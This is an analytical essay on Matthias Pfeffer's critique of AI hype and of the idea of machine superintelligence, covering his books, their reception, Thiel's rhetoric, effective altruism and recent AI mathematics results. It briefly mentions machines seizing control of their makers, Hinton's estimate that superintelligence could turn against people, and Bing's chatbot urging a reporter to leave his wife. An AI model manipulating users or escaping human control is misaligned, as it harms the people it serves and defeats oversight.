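# Matthias Pfeffer's critique of AI hype and machine superintelligence

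## Who Matthias Pfeffer is and what he has written on AI

Matthias Pfeffer (born 1961) is a German journalist and philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) as a question of political power. He argues that talk of coming superhuman AI works as an ideology, a set of beliefs that presents the interests of a powerful group, in this case the large technology companies, as necessary or good for everyone. Since 2020 he has made this case in essays and three books, two of them co-written.

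Readers need some terms to follow Pfeffer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all of that work. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

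Pfeffer studied philosophy under Herbert Schnädelbach, who had taken his doctorate with Theodor W. Adorno, and then went into television. For twenty years he was managing director and editor-in-chief of Focus TV, the production company of the news magazine *Focus*. He is also founding director of the Council for European Public Space, a non-profit that campaigns for a pan-European platform for news and information. This account comes from his publisher, Dietz in Bonn, in its announcement of *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde* (2026), by Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz.

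### The books before ChatGPT

Pfeffer wrote his first book on AI with Paul Nemitz, a lawyer and long-serving director for fundamental rights at the European Commission, who was responsible for introducing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In *Prinzip Mensch* ("the human principle"), Nemitz and Pfeffer (2020) ask who will make the decisions in future, and whether democracies can still control technical power once it is owned by a few companies, namely Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, which they shorten to GAFAM. The title alludes to two books they read in their youth, Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* and Ernst Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung*.

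Nemitz and Pfeffer distinguish two forms of power: rule *through* technology, in which people, companies or states use machines to dominate others, and rule *of* technology, in which machines set their own purposes and stop serving their makers. They think the first is already happening and give it priority over the second, which they consider a real possibility at an unknown date.

They mostly report other people's predictions of that unknown date. One prominent AI researcher, who did not want to be named, expected AI to win "every game" within five to ten years, including stock-market speculation and even elections. Ray Kurzweil of Google gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2029. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh had surveyed researchers and arrived at 2062. Stuart Russell of Berkeley thought it would take at least eighty years, but added that nuclear fission had also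 looked impossible until it happened. Others said that neural networks, the method behind most current AI, had already reached their limits. That opinion has held up worst, since ChatGPT and the systems that followed it run on neural networks.

Nemitz and Pfeffer did better with their own judgement, which they made more than two years before ChatGPT came out. They took Microsoft's recent investment in OpenAI as a sign that a lot might happen within ten years. They advised readers to watch especially OpenAI's research on persuasive machine-written language, because it affected the core of human autonomy and democracy.

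The book Pfeffer wrote alone, *Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human Thinking and Artificial Intelligence"), is a 184-page paperback that Dietz published in October 2021. Its subtitle, *Eine Aufforderung*, means a call or summons. The German National Library has digitised only the table of contents, and the fullest public account of the book is Dietz's description. The claims below are therefore in the publisher's words, though Dietz attributes the first to Pfeffer by name.

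The first claim is that we do not understand how AI both serves and rules us, and that this confusion is *gewollt* (intended). The charge of intent is hard to establish. People can be confused about a new technology because the subject is difficult and experts disagree, and companies can profit from confusion they did not create. To show intent, one would need to identify people who know better and prefer to keep the public confused. The description names no such people and offers no evidence. Pfeffer comes closest to making the case two years later, in the foreword to the English edition of the first book, where he and Nemitz attack OpenAI for keeping its algorithms and training data secret, officially for security reasons. That is deliberate concealment of how a product works, but it does not show that anyone set out to mislead the public about what AI is.

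The description next mentions self-driving cars and autonomous weapons and raises the question of whether a machine can be autonomous at all. Engineers call a car autonomous when it drives without a person at the wheel. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, on which Pfeffer draws, an autonomous being gives itself the law it acts on, and a car that picks its own route to an address its passenger typed in does not do that. The distinction matters because, if no machine can set its own ends, whatever looks like a takeover by machines must be the work of people acting through them, and the search for those responsible leads back to the owners. The description leaves the question open, though "at all" suggests doubt.

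The third theme is the thesis that a superior superintelligence will one day replace human beings. The publisher's text is less dismissive of this thesis than Pfeffer's later reputation might suggest. It calls the questions frightening, warns that it may one day be too late to face them, and doesn't try to refute the thesis. But the danger it goes on to describe is a different one, that a passive democracy falls to the digital corporations "and their intelligent artificial accomplices".

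Pfeffer, a philosopher, appeals here to readers' judgement, whereas his joint books with Nemitz, a Commission lawyer, appeal to legislators. According to the text, only critical thinking helps against such a takeover. *Prinzip Mensch* had closed with a long programme of legislation, and in 2023 Nemitz and Pfeffer would write that the answer "can only be law and strong institutions to enforce the law". The two remedies are compatible, since citizens have to understand a danger before they vote for laws against it.

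### What ChatGPT changed

*The Human Imperative* (Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2023) is the updated and adapted English edition of their 2020 text. They signed its foreword about five months after ChatGPT's public release. They did not want to withdraw anything, and they thought the worldwide excitement about the chatbot had made their analyses and demands more pressing. The part on technological power still has a chapter headed "Rule by technology comes before the rule of technology".

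In the foreword, Nemitz and Pfeffer also responded to the open letter of spring 2023 in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand others asked for a six-month halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. They found a pause sensible in principle but "completely unrealistic" in practice. They also objected that the letter drew too much attention to one danger, an uncontrolled superintelligence, when AI without any consciousness can do immense damage. Still, they wrote that experts increasingly believed superintelligence to be possible, and that although the risk might still be low, the consequences would be so massive that someone had to investigate it.

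The clearest change is in the treatment of language. In 2020 it came up in a closing remark about a laboratory worth watching. By 2023 large language models were described as "a new special form of power technology", because people organise their thinking, knowledge and actions through language. The view of OpenAI also changed. The first book mentions it without criticism as Microsoft's partner in an attempt to build AGI for the common good, but three years later the "Open" in its name was described as "a farce".

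Pfeffer returned to the theme in January 2024 with the essay "Demokratie statt Algokratie" ("Democracy instead of Algocracy") in the journal *Neue Gesellschaft/Frankfurter Hefte*. Algocracy is rule by algorithms in place of decisions reached by democratic debate. The word also appears in his most recent book, written with Nemitz and Jürgen Pfeffer, professor of computational social science at the Technical University of Munich. The English edition, *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, appeared in April 2026, two months before the German one. The title plays on Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. The book is about how a free society can keep its future open when companies and governments hope to calculate and steer it.

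Pfeffer and his two co-authors begin with the paradox that states and companies are racing to build a machine that, by definition, the winner will not be able to control. The machine would surpass people in thinking and deciding, and would act autonomously. They do not expect such a machine soon, but they do not rule it out. They add that an "AI dictatorship" needs no superintelligence, since an alliance of very rich companies with very powerful states would be enough. That alliance is the main novelty of 2026. The 2020 book used China as its chief example of a state that rules by means of AI, and treated the American companies mainly as private powers that escape the law. Pfeffer and his co-authors now see the American government under Donald Trump and the companies working together against democratic regulation.

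Much of Pfeffer's critique predates ChatGPT. In March 2020, in a prefatory note about the Covid-19 pandemic, Nemitz and Pfeffer wrote that the future is open, citing Jonas's incalculable "factor X" as the reason no one can compute it completely. They also described the world view behind digitalisation as an ideology that serves a "digital-economic complex". All three ideas return in 2026. Nemitz and Pfeffer were therefore not simply reacting to the boom in language models, and they did not derive the core of their critique from close study of these systems.

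Some of the vocabulary changed between 2020 and 2026. In 2020, general AI meant AI that could apply what it had learned in one field to another. In 2026, Pfeffer and colleagues describe AGI as a technology whose power could exceed human thinking and decision-making, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. The meaning of "existential" also varies. The 2023 foreword describes existential risks that arise from unintended side effects in a highly connected world, and it gives the harm done by targeted advertising on social media as a foretaste. That harm may be grave, but it is far from extinction. Anyone comparing Pfeffer's statements on existential risk with those of researchers who fear the end of humanity has to check each time whether both sides mean the same thing.

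### Reception

*Prinzip Mensch* was shortlisted for "Das Politische Buch", a prize of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats. The same foundation and two others helped pay for the translation. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank of the European centre-left, presents the 2026 book as one of its own. The 2023 English edition prints praise from the filmmaker Alexander Kluge, Alexander Pentland of the MIT Media Lab and Janosch Delcker of *Politico Europe*, who called it the book Silicon Valley won't like. Publishers choose such quotes, so they are weak evidence of how readers in general received the argument.

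The sociologist G. Günter Voß, emeritus at Chemnitz, gave the first book a long and mixed review. Voß (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und technologische Macht*, called it an inspiring and very important manifesto. He liked the history of ideas in Silicon Valley and the practical proposals for regulation. But he thought the book lacked an original position beyond summarising others, and failed to engage with the central argument of Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard economist who describes personal data as a new raw material of capitalism. He also saw a tension between the book's portrayal of the companies' power as almost inescapable and its trust in European regulation to contain that power.

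His sharpest complaint was that AI stays at the margin despite its prominence in the subtitle, and that on important points the reader is sometimes left with mere conceptual noise. The table of contents supports the first point, at least on the technology. In a main text of some 350 pages, AI gets about nine as one of ten "technologies of power", the question of when a superintelligence might take over gets two, and Kurzweil and his vision of technology in place of man get fourteen. From the start, then, Nemitz and Pfeffer gave far more space to the belief in superintelligence among people in Silicon Valley than to whether engineers might build it.

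### Which claims are Pfeffer's own

Voß thought he could tell the two authors apart. He credited the chapter on law to legal expertise and the chapter on the public sphere to a journalist who could not deny his ties to the big domestic media. His guess is plausible and has some bearing on the 2026 book, which has a chapter on universities and the media and sections on a common European public sphere, the cause Pfeffer's own organisation promotes. It remains a guess because Nemitz and Pfeffer write "we" throughout, signed the 2023 foreword together and titled their afterword "a work of friendship".

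It is harder to tell which ideas are Matthias Pfeffer's in the 2026 book, which has three authors. The contents page doesn't say who wrote each chapter, and the three hold the copyright jointly. Crediting Jürgen Pfeffer with the chapters on AI systems and the limits of technology, Nemitz with the chapter on law and Matthias Pfeffer with the philosophy would be a guess based on subject matter. The book uses theorems by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that AI has fixed limits. No heading in the 2020 book mentions either of them, so Jürgen Pfeffer, a computer scientist, may have contributed that argument.

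Pfeffer wrote only the 2021 book and the 2024 essay by himself, and both are shorter and much less accessible than the joint works. The fear that corporations will use AI to take power appears both in the description of his own book and in the joint works, so one can attribute it to him with some confidence. The detailed statements about AGI, control and the open future come from Pfeffer and his co-authors together.

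## The argument that superintelligence is an ideology serving technology companies

In *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, Pfeffer and colleagues argue that the large technology companies gain power by persuading everyone else that superior AI is bound to come. They make this argument in four steps across the introduction and the first two chapters.

The companies begin by presenting AI that surpasses people as the fixed goal of technical development. This is technological determinism, the view that people can neither choose nor stop the path technology takes. According to Pfeffer and colleagues, Silicon Valley has added the moral claim that this path is good, so people ought to help technology along it.

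The next step is to treat superior AI as inevitable, which removes the need for consent. If it is coming anyway, people can only adapt to it, and a parliament has no reason to debate whether anyone should build it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, likewise argues in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether it ought to exist.

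People who want to regulate the technology then appear to be obstructing progress or, in the religious version, serving the Antichrist. Democracy itself appears to be an enemy, because it is slow and gives people time to think.

In the last step, the companies come to dominate markets because fewer laws stand in their way. They also gain political power as firms and governments hand decisions on jobs, loans and early release from prison to automated systems. They can even make their own forecasts come true, since they can use the same personal data to predict behaviour and to steer it.

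Pfeffer and colleagues think technology companies care more about preparing people to accept rule by machines than about machines actually taking over. Their argument therefore doesn't assume that owners want a machine that would rule them. They agree that such a machine would make its makers obsolete, like the sorcerer's apprentice, and take their companies from them.

A second belief, which the writer Evgeny Morozov calls solutionism, supports the first. It holds that every social problem has a technical solution. Nemitz and Pfeffer called it "the great illusion of our time" in 2023 and listed the "ideology of total technical feasibility" as the last of eight sources of the companies' power. In the 2026 book, Pfeffer and colleagues argue that solutionism also relieves people of responsibility, because a machine seems to decide for them. But they go too far when they add that solutionism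 makes sense only in a world where everything is predetermined. An engineer can believe that technology will cure most diseases without believing that anyone can calculate the future.

### Evidence for the first step

The whole argument depends on the claim that the companies preach inevitability, but these chapters offer weak evidence for it. Pfeffer and colleagues cite Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable*, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen. Kelly is a technology journalist, so his book is weak evidence of what the companies preach. Kurzweil fits the claim well. Andreessen fits it less well, because the line they quote from him, that societies "like sharks, grow or die", is a warning, and warning people only makes sense if they have a choice.

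Pfeffer and colleagues also allege intent. In the English edition, the promises of an all-powerful AI serve to stage "a massive deception". The German edition has "ein gewaltiger Betrug", which can also mean a massive fraud, and fraud requires that the companies know their promises are false. There can be evidence of such knowledge. They cite American court filings alleging that Meta found evidence of harm from social media and buried it, but they offer nothing comparable about superintelligence.

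A weaker kind of inevitability doesn't require a law of technology. Each company and state may prefer a slower pace but press on because it expects its rivals to. Nemitz and Pfeffer reasoned this way in 2023, when they dismissed the six-month pause because hardly anyone would keep to it in a global race. This is a coordination problem, and states have sometimes solved such problems by treaty. Pfeffer and colleagues cite climate agreements as a precedent. Pfeffer's argument therefore works against the claim that nobody could ever stop AI, but it has much less force against the claim that stopping would be hard.

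### Popper and the laws of history

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in exile in New Zealand during the Second World War. His main target was historicism, the belief that history follows a known law towards a known end. For Nazis this law was the struggle between races, and for Stalinists it was the struggle between classes. Popper thought the belief dangerous because rulers who claim to know where history is going can present their own power as the means of getting there, treat opponents as people who merely delay salvation, and excuse any suffering on the way.

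Pfeffer and colleagues see the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where AGI takes the place of the classless society or the victorious race. They parody the East German leader Erich Honecker, who said shortly before the Berlin Wall fell that neither ox nor donkey could stop socialism in its course. Their version replaces socialism with AI. The parody is a fair argument against claims of inevitability, since Honecker's state was gone about a year later.

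In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. Historicists mistake trends for laws and so turn conditional forecasts into prophecies. Kurzweil does something very similar when he speaks of a "law of accelerating returns" and puts the singularity, the point after which people can no longer follow or control self-improving machines, in 2045.

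Other forecasters do not make this mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gives a probability of 10 to 20 per cent that a superintelligent AI will turn against people. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Pfeffer and colleagues also quote, wrote in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Popper did not object to conditional statements like these. Pfeffer and colleagues also rely on trends, as when they repeat a forecast that machines will soon produce more than 90 per cent of what is on the internet.

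### What the investors are buying

Pfeffer and colleagues, who consider superintelligence an illusion, argue that investors fund companies such as OpenAI because they expect a monopoly and its profits. In their view, the investment has little to do with the visions of Kurzweil or of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Digital markets have produced monopolies before, and Pfeffer and colleagues note that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, openly prefers monopoly to competition.

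This is plausible, but they quote no investor and analyse no investment. The two motives are also hard to separate. A company that alone possessed a machine that could do all intellectual work would have the most valuable monopoly in history, so an investor who hopes for monopoly may be counting on Altman's vision coming true. If investors do ignore the visions, the ideology would have to influence voters and legislators instead, since they can decide how freely the companies operate. That makes the theory more precise, and one could look for the effects in parliaments and opinion polls.

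The belief in superintelligence may be true even if technology companies profit from it. Vaccine makers profit when people believe that vaccines prevent disease, and clinical trials show that they do. A company's profit from a claim is a good reason to distrust its word and check the claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Pfeffer and colleagues accept this in practice, because they also argue that the central promises are false because nobody can calculate the future and computers have fixed limits. The charge of ideology depends on that further argument. If superintelligence is impossible, the companies' interest helps to explain why so many people expect it, but if it is possible, their interest explains only why the companies welcome that expectation.

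### Eleven theories under one heading

The second chapter describes eleven schools of thought under the heading "The neo-reactionary movement and its theories". They include transhumanism, the aim of overcoming illness, ageing and death by technical means, and singularitarianism, the expectation of Kurzweil's singularity. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. The list also includes libertarianism, a new eugenics and a Catholic movement that wants to put the state under the Church.

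Pfeffer and colleagues find that all of this devalues humanity and is hostile to democracy, and they can document both in some cases. The roboticist Hans Moravec called human beings "unfortunate hybrids, half biology, half culture". Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger whose company Thiel and Andreessen backed, wants to replace elected government with a monarch who runs the state like a chief executive.

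The second feature, hostility to democracy, is much harder to find elsewhere. It is well documented for Thiel, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land, who named the movement the "Dark Enlightenment", but the chapter also attributes it to people who share some of their interest in the future. The entries on transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism quote no adherent who opposes democracy, and Pfeffer and colleagues grant that transhumanism has socially progressive roots.

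### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel gets more space in the chapter than anyone else, under the heading "Apocalypse as a business model". Pfeffer and colleagues begin with Thiel's 2007 essay "The Straussian Moment", which draws on the philosopher Leo Strauss. On their reading, Thiel took the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that liberal societies cannot understand people who kill and die for a faith. This conclusion suited his company Palantir, which offered to find terrorists in data before they struck. Palantir had raised about $16 million by 2006 and was worth $350 billion in 2025. The match between Thiel's philosophy and his profit is striking, but Palantir already existed when he published the essay, and nothing shows that the essay brought in customers. The chapter also quotes the essay repeatedly without giving a reference.

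In their account of his later religious writings, Thiel's enemy is "either the UN, the EU or Greta Thunberg", and he declares Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, to be the Antichrist. The lectures he gave in San Francisco in September and October 2025 do not fully support this. Reason (2025), which obtained recordings, found that Thiel never explicitly identifies the Antichrist and describes a system he fears will arise this century. However, The Week's *Religion* quotes him as saying that the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer".

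Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned for years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and wants to stop its development. Thiel also called critics of AI in general "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Gazetteer SF also lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to establish research on existential risk, among the "doomers" Thiel has attacked. Pfeffer and colleagues thus assign Thiel and effective altruists to the same ideology, although Thiel had said in an earlier interview that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even as an effective altruist.

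Thiel does not fit the argument about inevitability either. He has complained for many years that technical progress has nearly stopped. In 2025 he compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and doubted that it would be enough to end the stagnation. He has also predicted that governments will regulate or outlaw AI. He fears that people can stop technology, which is the opposite of technological determinism.

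Later reporting, however, supports Pfeffer and colleagues on Thiel's interests. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*, in which the Antichrist is a benevolent administrator who speaks of safety and builds worldwide rules. Lichtenberg observes that this description fits everyone who might constrain Thiel's investments, and that it prevents debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with people they believe serve the Antichrist. He nevertheless thinks the theology is sincere. Sincere belief and business interest can go together, which is one more reason to be careful with the word "fraud".

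Defenders of the grouping could reply that these are disagreements within one community. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo pointed out, and the same few donors and companies appear on both sides. These ties are good evidence of a shared milieu but poor evidence of a shared doctrine, since one side wants an international halt to the most advanced AI and the other thinks such a halt would lead to tyranny. Andreessen's manifesto also lists "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy.

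### Effective altruism and hunger relief

Pfeffer and colleagues make their most specific accusation against effective altruism. They write that the movement's principles imply that people should give less to countries suffering from hunger and invest the money in AI companies, which might one day end hunger with artificial food. They cite nobody who recommends this, and the only work they mention in the entry is an essay on the benefits of AI by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

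The movement's spending looks different. GiveWell, its best-known charity evaluator, recommends mosquito nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and small payments to encourage parents to vaccinate their children. Global health received more of the movement's money than any other cause through the early 2020s. Pfeffer and colleagues also bring up Elon Musk's cuts to the American aid agency USAID, as if these belonged to the same programme. GiveWell responded with emergency grants to fill some of the gaps.

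Effective altruists have also funded AI companies. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, to gain influence over its approach to safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud, put about $500 million into Anthropic. Effective altruists therefore helped to build the industry they worry about, but these cases are not evidence of a policy of taking food aid to pay for it. Most of the movement's AI grants go to research on safety and policy.

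The arithmetic of longtermism gives the accusation better support. If a trillion people may live in the future, and each counts as much as a person alive today, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, more than almost any aid programme can. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to move money away from today's poor, and some longtermists have drawn that conclusion. Leading defenders of the movement reply that longtermism is only one position within it, and that most of them call the far future a key priority, not the only one.

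Even so, the calculation does not favour the companies. Pfeffer and colleagues write that it can justify speeding up uncontrolled AI for the sake of trillions of happy future people. Bostrom worked through this question in 2003 and reached the opposite conclusion. If the future is that large, a delay forfeits far less of it than extinction would, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A company could still misuse the calculation by leaving out the risk, which is the part longtermists care about most.

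### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Pfeffer and colleagues describe an ideology mostly from the books and essays of its leading figures. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland studied how such ideas reached the public, using three sets of material from November 2022 to August 2024. The first was archived versions of the websites of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the French Le Chat. The second was posts, blog entries and statements by 17 prominent men, including Altman, Musk, Hinton and Bostrom, whom he selected by following their references to one another. For the third, he searched the *New York Times* for three terms and narrowed the 97, 46 and 723 hits to 86 articles. In an interpretive analysis, he identified recurring metaphors, motifs and stories and grouped them by their role in the hype.

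Bareis found four building blocks of the hype. First, companies presented programs that continue text as if they were sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's start page invited users to "Ask me anything", and Meta's chatbot used nearly the same line, though the pages of Gemini, Le Chat and IBM's WatsonX were more sober. The chatbots' uncanny behaviour then frightened journalists and users, especially when Microsoft's Bing urged a *Times* reporter to leave his wife. The press also portrayed the technology giants as locked in battle. Finally, experts and company heads spoke of salvation or apocalypse, most visibly in the open letter that asked for a six-month pause and in a second letter of 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

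This partly supports the first step of the ideology argument. Companies did encourage inflated ideas of their products, and a small circle of men had an outsized influence on what the public expected of AI. But Bareis spreads the responsibility more widely. He found that the *Times* used the language of battle more than the chief executives did, and Sundar Pichai of Google told the paper that the word "race" worried him. Politicians also joined in. Bareis makes the serious charge that the promoters do not care whether what they say is true, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes bullshitters, but he does not think they lie.

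Bareis argues that the spectacle turns citizens into a passive audience who watch a future they feel unable to influence. His evidence about consent is suggestive, because he infers this from the texts and did not ask any readers. He also does not report having a second coder check his interpretations.

Bareis's material is evidence against the claim that belief in coming superintelligence makes regulation look like obstruction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year. In California, the Center for AI Safety, which had published that warning, helped draft a bill that would have made companies test their models and accept liability for catastrophic harm. The big companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis thinks the bill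 had the wrong priorities, but belief in dangerous AI still led to a bill that the companies wanted to stop. The last step of the argument is that the companies gain money and power, but Bareis says he did not consider investments and share prices, so his study cannot show who profited.

Bareis advises critics to ignore the promoters of hype or, failing that, to attack their authority to speak rather than the plausibility of their claims, since every rebuttal brings them more attention. This may be sound advice for dealing with salesmen, but critics who applied it to Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks on Bareis's list, would never find out whether these researchers are right. Popper, whose example Pfeffer and colleagues want to follow, asked open societies to answer their opponents with arguments.

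## The argument that machines cannot think or calculate the future

Besides the charge of ideology, Pfeffer and colleagues give four reasons in *The Open Future and Its Enemies* why machines cannot do what their makers promise. They argue that chatbots only imitate thought, that language models contain no more than the average of human knowledge, and that nobody can calculate the future. They add that the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that every computer program has limits.

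Superintelligence, however, depends on performance. A machine could far exceed people in intellectual work without understanding its output, foreseeing everything or being free of error. Even if these arguments are sound, therefore, they do not settle whether such a machine will exist.

### Imitation and projection

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Pfeffer and colleagues think the industry has turned this imitation game into deception. Companies design chatbots to write "I", display messages that they are thinking and express sympathy, and users respond by attributing a mind to the program.

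There is good evidence that people project minds onto machines. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum tested ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's sentences into a therapist's replies. His secretary knew how simple it was, yet she asked him to leave the office while she confided in it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, who worked at Google, concluded from long exchanges with the company's LaMDA model that it was sentient. A user's impression is poor evidence of whether a chatbot thinks. Nor can anybody infer much about today's systems from ELIZA's crude rules.

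Pfeffer and colleagues use the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to argue that machines do not think. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. Questions written in Chinese come in on slips of paper under the door, and the person looks up which characters to send back. The answers are sensible, but the person never understood the questions. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Critics reply that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, book and slips might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

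Philosophers have not settled that dispute, but the superintelligence thesis doesn't depend on it. In Pfeffer and colleagues' own version of the story, the rule book is so thick that the person using it can answer questions a native speaker can't, so the system outperforms the native speaker without understanding anything.

Following Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, they also argue that machines lack the living body, with its senses and emotions, on which human reason depends. People learn from mistakes because they have to live with the consequences. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe can recognise the animal at the zoo, whereas an image-recognition system needs thousands of pictures. People also give and weigh reasons, while a language model calculates which word is likely to come next.

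The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg makes a similar case in an hpd interview, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026) ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"). He says that current systems cannot relate the endless variety of sensory input to a few abstract patterns, and that they lack the stable goals every squirrel is born with. But he thinks that after a "fundamental revolution" in method, engineers could build a machine that starts with simple goals and matures through play and physical contact with its surroundings. If he is right, the argument from the body counts only against present designs, not against machines in general.

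The point about reasons is more useful in law than in technology forecasts. Pfeffer and colleagues note that citizens in a constitutional state have a right to know the grounds for decisions about them, because a judge cannot review a decision without stated grounds. A system that cannot supply grounds that would stand up in court should not be used for such decisions, however accurate it is.

They also argue that a machine cannot be autonomous, a question the description of Pfeffer's 2021 book left open. They say autonomy requires insight and free self-determination, and even the developers cannot see how a neural network arrives at its results. The point about developers is odd, because neuroscientists cannot determine a person's reasons by examining their brain either, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack autonomy.

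### The average of human knowledge

Pfeffer and colleagues base their claim about invention on the way language models store words. A program represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In Word2Vec, which Google trained on six billion words of news in 2013, "backpack" has a similarity of 0.49 to "laptop" and −0.11 to "table", on a scale that generally runs from −1 to 1. These numbers help a program work out that "it" refers to the laptop in "Peter puts the laptop on the table because it doesn't fit in his backpack". Newer models also calculate how each word relates to all the others in the text.

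Pfeffer and colleagues regard the result of training AI on texts by hundreds of millions of people as an average of what those people knew. Each human brain, by contrast, forms its own connections, and one person who sees the world a little differently is often enough for a discovery. They write in the third chapter that AI systems "can never achieve this innovative power of billions of different brains". They are more cautious in the introduction, where they say invention will stay out of AI's reach for the foreseeable future, or "sehr lange" (for a very long time) in the German edition.

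A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the preceding text, so "average" is a misleading word for what it computes. The probabilities change with the text, and the opening of a research paper calls for a different continuation than the opening of a school essay. When Pfeffer and colleagues asked ChatGPT a hundred times to continue "Once upon a time there was a …", it produced a range of answers with a strong favourite: "small village" 60 times, "small kingdom" 14 times, "powerful kingdom" seven times and "young girl" six times.

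A system that pools human knowledge need not perform like an average human, as an example from the book itself shows. Doctors labelled hundreds of thousands of images to train programs that detect skin cancer. Pfeffer and colleagues rightly insist that the doctors contributed to the programs' success, but they also grant that the programs far surpass any single person.

Training also no longer consists only of imitating texts. As the book explains, DeepMind's chess and Go programs learned by playing against themselves, with wins and losses as feedback and no human games to copy. Developers increasingly use such feedback for language models too. When a computer can check an answer, this method can reward a solution that no person has written down.

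Mathematics offers the clearest test, because a proof of an open problem cannot already be in the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, existed the next day.

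A month later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers much like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Computers can find determinants quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November.

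These results were not isolated flukes. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made headway on roughly one in eleven.

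In their book, published in April, Pfeffer and colleagues predicted that progress in language models would flatten out and that the models would become "Google on steroids", ever better at retrieving known facts. They also warned readers not to be impressed by high test scores, since companies train chatbots on the tests. The warning is sensible for exams whose answers are on the internet, but training on the tests cannot explain the models' success on problems that had no known answer.

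Their example of a language model that occasionally completes "1+1" with "=3" is outdated for a different reason. It describes a language model without tools, and they note that developers now connect chatbots to calculators and programming tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, up from about 5 per cent for the best system in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026).

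Even if the proofs only recombine known techniques, as a defender of the argument could say, recombination was enough to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A better objection is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. A proof is either valid or not, so a program can try many routes and discard the failures. Nobody has a comparable test for a new political idea or a good novel. People also chose most of these problems, and finding a question worth asking is a kind of invention too. The general claim that AI cannot invent is false, though it may remain true for longer in fields where results are harder to check.

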